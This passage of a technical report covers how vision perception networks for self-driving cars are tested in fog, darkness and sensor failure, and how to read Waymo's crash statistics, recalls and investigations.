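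The most direct test is to hide part of the image and see whether the output changes. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) does this with medical vision-language models, covering each of 256 patches in turn. It also compares the models' attention maps with radiologists' outlines, and checks whether the maps overlap the marked area more than they overlap boxes that the researchers had moved or placed at random. Every vision-language model failed at least one of the three tests. Classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays passed all three, so it is reasonable to require products to pass them.

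CNNs need the same scrutiny because their heatmaps can also highlight areas that didn't affect the output. For either kind of network, an assessor can hide the highlighted region, then hide a random region of the same size, and compare how much the output changes. If hiding the region highlighted for a tumour changes the outline no more than hiding healthy tissue does, the hospital shouldn't show the heatmap to clinicians as an explanation.

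## Test driving perception in fog, darkness and camera failure

Nearly all cars drive at night and in the rain, while few will ever encounter an attacker with a printed poster. Darkness, fog and camera failure affect some perception networks more than others, partly because networks differ in how they combine images from their cameras.

### From camera images to a map

A camera image shows the direction of an object but not its distance. A shape 40 pixels high could be a child nearby or an adult further away. To place the person on a bird's-eye-view map, the network has to estimate the distance.

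Some networks, such as Lift-Splat, BEVDet and BEVDepth, first predict a depth for each part of the image. They then move the image features out to that depth and flatten the result onto a map of the ground. If the depth is wrong, the features end up in the wrong place on the map, and every later step uses those misplaced features.

Transformers can avoid the depth estimate by starting from positions in space and finding the matching points in the images. DETR3D uses object queries, which are learned lists of numbers. From each query, the network proposes a position for one object and then collects the image features at the matching point. BEVFormer instead uses a 200 × 200 grid of queries, each covering a square of ground 51 cm wide, so its map reaches about 51 metres from the car in each direction.

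Each query collects camera features for four points at different heights. Li and colleagues write this cross-attention for a query $q$ as

$$\text{SCA}(q)=\frac{1}{|V_{\text{hit}}|}\sum_{i\in V_{\text{hit}}}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\text{DeformAttn}(q,\,p_{ij},\,F_i)$$

Here $V_{\text{hit}}$ is the set of cameras that cover the square, $p_{ij}$ is where point $j$ appears in camera $i$, and $F_i$ contains that camera's features. DeformAttn mixes a few features near $p_{ij}$, each with its own weight. If a camera fails, the squares that only it covers get no useful features from the current images.

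BEVFormer's memory of its previous map can partly fill such a gap. Li and colleagues tested the effect of this memory on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 drives of about 20 seconds each, recorded with six cameras. Its main measure is the nuScenes detection score (NDS):

$$\text{NDS}=\frac{1}{10}\left[5\,\text{mAP}+\sum_{k=1}^{5}\bigl(1-\min(1,e_k)\bigr)\right]$$

Mean average precision (mAP) rises when a model finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. The five errors $e_k$ measure mistakes in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as whether a car is parked. With memory, BEVFormer's NDS rose from 0.448 to 0.517, and its average velocity error fell from 0.80 to 0.39 metres per second. It also found more of the mostly hidden objects.

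The published model is slow, however. On the graphics processor that Li and colleagues used, it took 0.54 seconds to process each set of images, and a car at 50 km/h travels 7.5 metres in that time. The convolutional backbone took up most of the processing time.

### RoboBEV: eight ways to damage the images

*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) measures how much the performance of such networks drops when their images deteriorate. Its benchmark, RoboBEV, applies eight corruptions (brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur, reduced colour depth, failed cameras and lost frames) at three severities to each image in the nuScenes validation set, producing 866,736 images. In the most severe camera-failure test, five of the six cameras fail. The researchers tested 33 models across four tasks: detecting objects,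 segmenting the map, estimating depth and predicting which parts of space are occupied.

They use two measures. For corruption $i$ at severity $l$, the corruption error compares a model's shortfall with that of a baseline, DETR3D:

$$\text{CE}_i=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3}(1-\text{NDS}_{i,l})}{\sum_{l=1}^{3}(1-\text{NDS}^{\text{baseline}}_{i,l})}$$

The resilience rate compares the model with itself on undamaged images:

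$$\text{RR}_i=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3}\text{NDS}_{i,l}}{3\times\text{NDS}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Averaging over the eight corruptions gives mCE, where lower is better, and mRR, where higher is better.

BEVFormer's results in fog show why both resilience rate and corruption error are necessary. Its NDS is 0.5174 on clean images and averages 0.4069 in fog, so its resilience rate is 0.4069 / 0.5174 = 78.6%. DETR3D averages 0.3912 in fog, so BEVFormer's corruption error is (1 − 0.4069) / (1 − 0.3912) = 97.4%. BEVFormer is slightly better than DETR3D in fog, but it has lost 21% of its clean score, while DETR3D has lost only 7%.

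The last four columns of the table show the share of the clean score that each model kept.

| Model | Method | Clean NDS | mCE | mRR | Dark | Snow | Fog | Failed cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | Object queries | 0.422 | 100.0% | 70.8% | 66% | 45% | 93% | 68% |
| BEVFormer (base) | Grid queries, memory | 0.517 | 98.0% | 60.4% | 49% | 36% | 79% | 61% |
| PETR (ResNet-50) | Object queries | 0.367 | 111.0% | 61.3% | 43% | 39% | 78% | 63% |
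| BEVDet (ResNet-50) | Depth | 0.377 | 115.1% | 51.8% | 29% | 17% | 65% | 66% |
| BEVDet (small Swin) | Depth | 0.404 | 116.5% | 46.3% | 12% | 17% | 61% | 65% |
| SOLOFusion (short memory) | Depth, memory | 0.391 | 108.7% | 61.5% | 52% | 27% | 77% | 65% |
| SOLOFusion (short and long memory) | Depth, memory | 0.538 | 92.9% | 64.5% | 49% | 26% | 83% | 71% |

Snow lowered most models' scores the most, while fog and excess brightness usually lowered them the least. Models that scored higher on clean images generally scored higher on corrupted ones too, but they didn't keep a larger share of their clean score. Sparse4D had the highest clean score of the camera-only detectors, 0.544, yet its mean corruption error (mCE) was the same as DETR3D's, and it kept a smaller share of its clean score than DETR3D did under every corruption. A supplier's benchmark result on clean images therefore can't show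 how steeply performance will fall on corrupted ones.

#### Pretraining, depth and memory

Xie and colleagues trained one version of BEVDet starting from weights already trained to detect objects in three dimensions. This raised the share of its performance it kept in darkness from 29% to 37%, and in snow from 21% to 25%. But the share fell from 64% to 55% in fog, and fell slightly with failed cameras.

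Networks that don't estimate depth generally kept more of their score. The comparison is uneven, because most of the depth-based models had smaller input images and no pretraining, according to the settings listed in *RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023). PETR and BEVDet with ResNet-50 backbones are a closer match, since neither had pretraining. PETR, which doesn't estimate depth, still kept more of its score than BEVDet in darkness (43% against 29%) and snow (39% against 17%), although its images were larger. Depth estimation is a plausible explanation for the difference, because BEVDepth's depth estimates changed most in snow and darkness, where its detection score also fell a lot.

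The depth-free networks use attention to build the map, so this is some evidence in favour of transformers. The results for backbones are evidence against them. In darkness, BEVDet kept 29% of its performance with a ResNet-50 backbone but only 12% with a small Swin transformer. An assessor therefore needs to know which part of a network uses attention.

Memory helped most with missing images. Combining short-term and long-term memory raised the share of its score that SOLOFusion kept from 65% to 71% with failed cameras and from 56% to 64% with lost frames. It didn't raise the share kept in darkness or snow, though the absolute scores improved. If every recent frame is dark, the memory contains only dark frames. Xie and colleagues also found that BEVFormer's internal errors grew over successive damaged frames.

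Training on the corruptions used in a test can make a model look much more robust. It doubled BEVFormer's NDS in snow, from 0.186 to 0.381, but hardly changed its score with failed cameras (0.315 to 0.327). Xie and colleagues advise against this for models that will be evaluated on their RoboBEV test. A buyer who receives a RoboBEV score should ask whether the supplier trained the model on the same simulated weather.

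### When a whole sensor is missing

Adding lidar protects a driving system against bad camera images, but the system can become dependent on the lidar. Xie and colleagues tested BEVFusion, which combines both sensors, by switching off one at a time.

| BEVFusion | Sensors in the test | NDS | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both | Both | 0.714 | 0.685 |
| Trained on both | Lidar only | 0.680 | 0.625 |
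| Trained on both | Cameras, with lidar only in front | 0.334 | 0.079 |
| Trained on cameras only | Cameras only | 0.412 | 0.356 |

The fused model performed almost as well without its cameras, but losing most of the lidar data cut its mAP by 89%, making it far worse than a model trained to work with cameras alone. The researchers had to keep the lidar points within 45 degrees of straight ahead, because the NDS fell to zero with no points at all. A second sensor therefore counts as a backup only after someone has tested the system without the first.

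A poor camera image can also make a fused model perform worse than one that uses only lidar. In simulated darkness, the fused version of BEVFusion scored 0.679, slightly below the 0.693 of a version trained and tested on lidar alone. RoboBEV doesn't test fused models in fog or snow, when a car most needs its sensors to compensate for each other, because those conditions would affect the lidar as well.

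### Does simulated fog predict real fog?

Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. A standard physical model, Koschmieder's law, gives the colour of a foggy pixel as

$$I=J\,e^{-\beta d}+A\,(1-e^{-\beta d})$$

where $J$ is the colour in clear air, $A$ the colour of the fog, $d$ the distance and $\beta$ the density of the fog. If 5% of the contrast remains at 50 metres, $\beta$ is about 0.06, and a pedestrian 10 metres away keeps 55% of the contrast. RoboBEV's fog has settings for thickness and smoothness but none for distance, so it can't reproduce this difference.

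In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) took many segmentation networks trained on clear street scenes and compared their scores on simulated corruptions with their scores on ACDC, a set of real driving images from fog, rain, snow and night. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of scores would mean that the simulation predicted perfectly which networks did better on the real images.

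| Simulated | Real | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. The low figure for night is less surprising, since the usual brightness corruption makes images lighter. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable proxy overall. That is reasonable for ranking networks by average robustness, but a correlation between rankings doesn't show how many pedestrians a network will miss in real fog.

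More realistic simulated fog doesn't fully solve the problem. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, built a fog simulator that uses the distance to every part of the scene. Older simulators often left the far background clear or gave the fog a blue or green tint. People preferred the new images to those from an older method in 93% of 440 comparisons. Yet when the researchers trained detectors on this fog and then fine-tuned them on real fog in the standard way, the detectors did worse than ones trained on real fog alone. With a learning rate ten times higher, the simulated fog helped by at most 0.0117 mAP.

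#### Results in real bad weather

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 images from clear days and tested them on ACDC without further training. The table gives the fall in mAP from the clear-weather score. The last column is the average score in bad weather divided by the clear-weather score.

| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Share kept |
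|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% | 0.73 |
| YOLOv8m | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% | 0.75 |
| YOLO11m | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% | 0.75 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% | 0.80 |
| DETR | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% | 0.69 |

Night was by far the worst condition. YOLO11m found 55% of the labelled people on clear days and 36% at night. Mahin and colleagues call Faster R-CNN "moderately robust" because it kept 80% of its score on average, but it lost half at night.

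DETR, the only transformer detector in the test, lost the most accuracy, but it was already weak on clear days, with an mAP of 0.28 compared with 0.68 for YOLO11m. All five detectors were trained for 100 rounds, and Li and colleagues point out that DETR needs unusually long training. Identical training is again a confound, so the result doesn't show that attention works badly in darkness.

Three detectors scored at least as well in fog as on clear days, which suggests that the ACDC scenes are easier in other ways, perhaps because they come from different places. If so, the drops in the other columns underestimate the effect of those conditions. The figures for some vehicles also come from very few examples, such as the 22 trucks in the night images.

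Training on bad weather helps but doesn't remove the problem. *LiDSeg* (2026) reports that a segmentation network scored 75% on ACDC after training on the dataset's real images, but night was still its hardest condition.

Small test sets are common in this field. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, a well-known set of real fog images, contains 101 images. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes a larger source, DENSE, which researchers collected over more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe. Its real fog has visibility of 20 to 100 metres, but the study used only 442 DENSE fog samples for testing. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* also notes that most studies report average precision, which covers many possible confidence thresholds, while a car has to run at one.

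Weather labels can also mislead, because two recordings labelled "snow" can be very different tests for a camera. *RAF* (2026) re-sorted the 58 sequences of K-Radar, a bad-weather dataset, by how much of the camera image was visible. The view was clear in 21 sequences, partly covered in 28, and completely hidden by snow, rain or fog in nine.

### The newest pretrained backbones

Large pretrained ViTs look more promising than the older backbones in RoboBEV. In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to restyle recorded street scenes, for instance with heavy snow or a sunset, while keeping the road layout. They tested each of three planning networks with its original backbone and with DINOv3, a recent pretrained ViT whose weights they kept frozen. On the restyled images, driving scores fell by 5.8% to 10.1% with the original backbones and by 0.7% to 1.0%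 with DINOv3.

Fine-tuning removed much of this benefit. With a smaller DINOv3, the loss was 2.2% when the backbone stayed frozen and 7.5% when the researchers trained it along with the planner. The fine-tuned version scored slightly higher on ordinary scenes, so a developer who tested only on those would choose the less robust network.

A generator produced the images in this test, but real darkness or fog removes information that restyling may keep. *ICM* (2026) provides some evidence from real weather, finding that a DINOv3 backbone was a much stronger starting point for adapting a segmentation network from clear streets to ACDC. But *U-SEG* (2026) reports that DINOv2, the previous generation, mostly did worse than a basic ResNet-50 when trained on two driving datasets, and better on a more varied collection of everyday scenes. Longer training and partial freezing didn't help, and the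 researchers blamed the lack of variety in the driving data. A pretrained ViT is worth trying, but using one isn't evidence that a system is robust.

### Why a detection score is a poor measure of safety

All the detection scores above treat a missed object the same wherever it is. Missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course, to use an example from *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026).

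They propose measuring how hard the car would have to brake. For an object at distance $R$ that moves at a steady speed, with a closing speed $\Delta v$ and a reaction time $t$, the necessary deceleration is

$$a=\frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R-\Delta v\,t)}$$

A car that is travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary vehicle in its lane, and takes 0.3 seconds to react, can stop in time by braking gently, at 2.1 metres per second squared, if it first detects the vehicle at 50 metres. If it first detects the vehicle at 20 metres, it needs an emergency stop at 6.1 metres per second squared. At 10 metres it would need 16.5, which is more than the tyres can deliver.

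For missed objects, the researchers record the highest value of $a$ during the miss. For false detections, they add up the speed the car would lose by braking for objects that aren't there. One detector reported a non-existent object for 19 seconds, which would have slowed the car by 26 km/h. On two large driving datasets, 65% to 93% of perception errors fell below the researchers' thresholds for a critical error.

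The remaining errors may still be common, and the others may still be harmful. In one recording, BEVFusion failed to detect a vehicle in the car's own lane for 16 seconds, yet the measure peaked at only 2.4, partly because the car making the recording slowed down. A car that relied on BEVFusion might not have slowed. Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for finding errors worth studying, not as a replacement for tests in which the car responds.

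Other planning-aware measures score detections differently. PKL, an older measure, compares the path a planner chooses from the detections with the path it chooses from the true objects. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) leaves out hidden objects and compares the corners of boxes instead of their centres, since planning depends on how much clearance the car has. *EPSM* (2025) weights each object by how necessary it is to detect and how severe a collision with it would be.

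The same problem affects systems that use a vision-language model, as Waymo's does. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, asked such models whether it was safe to proceed in darkened, blurred or partly covered street scenes. The models' answers were only weakly and inconsistently related to a segmentation network's performance on the same images, so developers have to test the language model's safety judgements directly.

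#### Closed-loop tests

In a closed-loop test, such as Mallak and Maalouf's simulator study, a car that detects an obstacle late also has less time for its next decision, an effect that can't be seen in a replayed recording. NAVSIM, which Wang and colleagues used, is only partly closed-loop. Its harder test set adds 4,164 synthetic scenes to 244 real ones, and the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. The driving score multiplies its safety terms, so an at-fault collision can reduce the whole score to zero even if the rest of the drive was smooth.

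One planner scored 84.7 on the ordinary recorded scenes and 25.2 on the harder set. The scenes differ, so closed-loop effects don't account for the whole gap, but a developer who tested only on the ordinary scenes would have missed the low score.

### A test plan

The distance at which a car must detect an obstacle depends on its speed and the road surface. The car in the earlier braking example, travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road, stopped in about 18 metres. If rain reduces its braking from 7 metres per second squared to 4, it needs 28 metres. If packed snow reduces it to 2, it needs 52 metres, just beyond the edge of BEVFormer's map. A car with that map would have to drive more slowly on snow even if its cameras worked perfectly.

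The plan below is for a car that drives in towns at up to 50 km/h. Its thresholds are examples rather than an official standard. The 90% threshold is the level that Mahin and colleagues call highly robust, but this plan applies it separately to each condition and each type of road user, so that good results in fog can't offset bad ones at night.

| Condition | Severities | Accept if | Stop the release if |
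|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Visibility of 100, 50 and 20 m, on roads and in a fog chamber | The car always drives slowly enough to stop within the distance at which it detects people | It drives too fast to stop within that distance |
| Night | Street lighting, no lighting, oncoming headlights | Recall is at least 90% of the daytime figure for each type of road user | Recall for pedestrians or cyclists is below 80% of the daytime figure |
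| Rain and snow | Light and heavy, with the camera view clear, partly covered and fully covered | As for night, with stopping distances for wet and snowy roads | The car keeps its normal speed with a fully covered camera |
| Failed camera | Each camera alone, then each neighbouring pair, with black, frozen and blurred images | The car reports the fault within a second and slows or stops safely | Any failure goes unreported |
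| Failed lidar or radar | Partial and complete loss | The car can stop safely using the remaining sensors | Objects vanish from the map and the car drives on |
| Combinations | Night with rain, then with one dirty camera as well | The car meets the limits for each condition, or refuses to drive | It causes a collision in any closed-loop run |

The number of trials limits how low a miss rate a test can establish. If a car detects the pedestrian in all of $n$ independent encounters, the developer can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about $3/n$. A perfect result on 101 foggy images would still allow a miss rate of about 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss, and frames from the same drive don't count as independent.

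Simulation is the cheapest way to search for failures across many combinations of conditions. Real recordings then show whether the perception network fails under the same conditions, and track tests with dummy pedestrians show whether the whole car stops in time. The car should pass these tests with the same confidence threshold and computing speed as the version on sale. Crashes of Tesla cars in reduced visibility are a reason to test the driver's warning too. If the car hits a dummy it had room to avoid, the developer should stop the release, whatever the average score. The developer should repeat all the tests after any change to the cameras, the network or its training data.

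## Read the crash record of automated vehicles

Test plans cover the hazards that engineers thought of, but cars also meet other hazards on public roads. Crash records are therefore the most direct evidence of how often a finished car hits something or is hit by another vehicle, but they are much weaker evidence about its perception model. A car can fail to detect a pedestrian and still avoid a crash because the person steps back, or it can detect the pedestrian in good time and crash because its planner chose the wrong response.

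As of late 2026, there is strong evidence that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. There is much less evidence on deaths, freeway driving and other companies' cars, and no published crash data isolate the effect of a vision transformer.

### The IIHS study

The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years.

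Comparing raw crash reports would make driverless cars look far worse than they are, because companies and human drivers report different kinds of crashes. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Until a change in 2025, these included incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. Human drivers generally have to report only crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage. Even so, about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

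The researchers therefore filtered the federal reports from 2021 to 2024:

1. They removed hundreds of duplicate records.
2. They removed incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place. This left 736 crashes.
3. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted any crash in which an airbag deployed, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene.

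Only 159 crashes, or 22%, passed the last step. Waymo's cars accounted for 89, 64 of them in driverless operation. Waymo was the only company that published its driverless mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a crash rate for the others.

Waymo's cars covered about 50 million driverless miles in the period, which gives 64 / 50 = 1.28 crashes per million miles. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected count. An approximate 95% interval is then

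$$\frac{64\pm1.96\sqrt{64}}{50}\approx0.97\text{ to }1.59$$

or about 1.0 to 1.6 crashes per million miles. Collision Repair Mag gives the human total as 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and even the top of the interval is about 60% lower.

The interval allows for chance but not for mistakes in judging the reports. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes, so the researchers would have had to wrongly discard about 139 to account for the whole difference. The comparison is also biased against Waymo, because the researchers counted every Waymo crash that a reasonable person would have reported, and human drivers often don't report such crashes.

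Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles in Austin, a distance that would produce about two crashes at the average human rate for the four cities. Two crashes over that distance are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per million miles, so the Austin figure is not evidence that Waymo is either safe or unsafe there. Waymo's smaller advantage in San Francisco is harder to dismiss, and the company's own data help to explain it.

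### Waymo's comparison and the choice of benchmark

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's peer-reviewed study, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The largest reduction was in injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (95% interval 87% to 99%). None of the eleven crash types showed a statistically significant increase.

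Waymo has since extended the comparison several times. A June 2026 update covered more than 220 million miles up to March, and its online data hub now covers 271.3 million miles up to the end of June. The company reports that its vehicles had 82% fewer injury crashes over that distance than human drivers would have had, 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

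The last figure comes from very few events. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than expected for human drivers, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. A count of three has a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, before allowing for errors in the estimate for human drivers.

The table compares the IIHS results by city with Waymo's latest figures for injury crashes.

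| City | IIHS: difference in police-reportable crashes, to 2024 | Waymo: difference in injury crashes, to June 2026 | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% | −71% | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −65% | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| San Francisco | −35% | −90% | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Austin | +4% | −84% | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | Not included | −87% | 0.81 | 6.44 |

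Waymo's injury rate differs little between cities, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold. San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes mainly because its human benchmark is the highest.

One of the two adjustments that raise Waymo's benchmarks gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense districts. It is reasonable to compare a taxi that works downtown with people who drive there. The different treatment of location may explain some of the gap between 35% and 90% in San Francisco, although IIHS also counted less serious crashes and covered an earlier period.

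The other adjustment corrects for crashes that human drivers don't report. Waymo assumes that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so it divides the police figure by 0.68. Without this correction, the overall benchmark would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82% to 74%. The correction is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city. But the airbag comparison also shows an 82% reduction without it, so the result doesn't depend on this correction.

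A mismatch in units can distort a comparison in the opposite direction. Police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in the United States in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company counts each crash of its own vehicles, so its rate should be compared with the rate for crashed vehicles. The rate of 1.28 from the IIHS study is 61% lower than that, but would look only 33% lower if compared with the rate for crashes.

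Critics also question which humans belong in the benchmark. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper on insurance pricing, describes one comparison with a stricter benchmark, using insurance claims from 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models, so the age of the car explains little of the difference.

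Professional drivers may be a harder standard to meet. Impact NYC, a group that compared Waymo with New York's for-hire vehicles, argued that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but a higher rate of serious ones. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says that claim is wrong. Waymo's data hub includes no miles in New York, so anyone using it for this comparison has to separate the effects of the driver and the city. A city that wants to replace taxis with robotaxis still needs to compare the two, preferably on the same streets.

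### Crash types and driving conditions

Some types of crash depend more on perception than others. This table gives Waymo's injury crashes up to June 2026.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
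| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The low number of pedestrian crashes is hard to explain unless the cars usually detect people in time, though lower speeds would also reduce crashes. It doesn't show which sensor or network detected the people.

Waymo's rate of rear-end injury crashes is about half the human rate, but these crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes and only about a sixth of the human total. The shares alone could therefore mislead a reader into thinking that Waymo is prone to rear-end crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers, explains that a type can make up a larger share simply because other types have fallen further.

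Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. Good detection would produce the first result, but so would a longer following distance. The second suggests that braking for objects that aren't there, if it happens, hasn't raised the rate of these crashes above that of human drivers.

Crash data are much less informative about darkness and weather, the conditions that caused the largest losses in the perception tests. Waymo's benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, because public mileage data are annual averages. The cities it covers also have little snow. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites an earlier matched comparison in which automated vehicles had fewer accidents than human drivers in most situations, but 5.25 times as many at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as many when turning. This is a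 reason to look for a weakness in low light, but confirming one would require knowing how many miles each group drove at dawn and dusk.

### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Deaths are too rare for the methods above. The $3/n$ limit on the miss rate in the driving test plan is known as the rule of three, and it also works for miles. If people die at a rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of driving $m$ miles without a death is $e^{-rm}$. This falls to 5% when

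$$m=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{r}\approx\frac{3}{r}$$

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the fatality rate for human driving in the United States at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. A fleet would therefore need to drive about 214 to 272 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no worse, and any death would increase that distance.

| Deaths in the fleet's crashes | Miles needed if the human rate is 1.4 | Miles needed if the human rate is 1.1 |
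|---|---|---|
| 0 | 214 million | 272 million |
| 1 | 339 million | 431 million |
| 2 | 450 million | 572 million |
| 5 | 751 million | 956 million |

Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the minimum needed even for a fleet with no deaths. The company says it has not driven enough to find a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, so it publishes no separate comparison. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman, who researches self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, says it would take a billion miles to know. That figure is sensible because, as the last row shows, even a fleet with less than half the human death rate might have five deaths in a billion miles, and it would only just pass.

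These totals are probably too low for Waymo's case. The national death rate includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's crash comparison covers city streets. If the human death rate on those streets is lower, Waymo needs more miles to show that it matches it. The rule also assumes that the system stays the same, but Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. At the 4 million miles a week it reported in June, Waymo would need more than a year to collect 214 million miles on one version.

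### Recalls and investigations

Recall reports describe individual failures in more detail than crash rates do. Waymo's recalls since late 2025 mostly concern what the car did after detecting something, although at least one also involves recognition.

| Recall decision | What happened | Did the car detect the hazard? | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Cars passed stopped school buses | Yes, they slowed or stopped, then moved off | Prediction and priorities |
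| April 2026 | A car entered a flooded road | Yes, it slowed but carried on | Choice of response |
| June 2026 | Cars entered freeway construction zones | Not always | Recognition, priorities or both |
| November 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | Not established | Waymo is still developing a remedy |
| November 2026 | A collision followed after an obstruction hid a police officer directing traffic | Yes, at first | Possibly memory or choice of response |

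Before the school-bus recall, Waymo had changed how its software predicted the behaviour of other road users. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that some cars then classified themselves as blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of its way. A better image backbone would not have corrected that decision. In the flood recall, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

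The construction-zone recall is the closest to a perception fault. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs in April and drove past them. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributed the May events to giving too much priority to other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. Because of the "and/or", somebody outside the company can't tell which part failed.

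By 29 June, Waymo had updated all the affected cars to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority. Yet between 1 October and 9 November, its cars were involved in another eleven closed-lane incidents, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide.

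None of the eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury, so a crash rate would not have revealed the fault. The published crash comparisons also exclude freeways. A company can therefore have an excellent crash record despite a serious fault, and an assessor should read incident reports as well as crash records.

The school-bus remedy is in doubt too. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query in November into whether the update worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, is also examining the incidents in Austin. Until both agencies finish, Waymo's explanation of the cause is plausible but unconfirmed.

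NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a crash near a primary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. A driverless Waymo hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported to NHTSA that the child had minor injuries. If the SUV hid the child from every sensor, the network could not have detected the child before they ran out, but the car could still have driven more slowly past a school at drop-off time. To judge the car's perception, investigators need to know when the child first became visible and how soon afterwards the car detected them.

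### Why Tesla's record is harder to read

In most Teslas that use automated steering and braking, a person has to supervise and can prevent a crash. Suppose one network makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and its drivers correct 99 out of 100. Another makes such an error every 100,000 miles, but its drivers trust it more and correct only 90 out of 100. Both cars crash once every million miles, although the second network is ten times more reliable. IIHS warns that supervising automation is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much, so the share of errors that drivers correct can change as the software improves.

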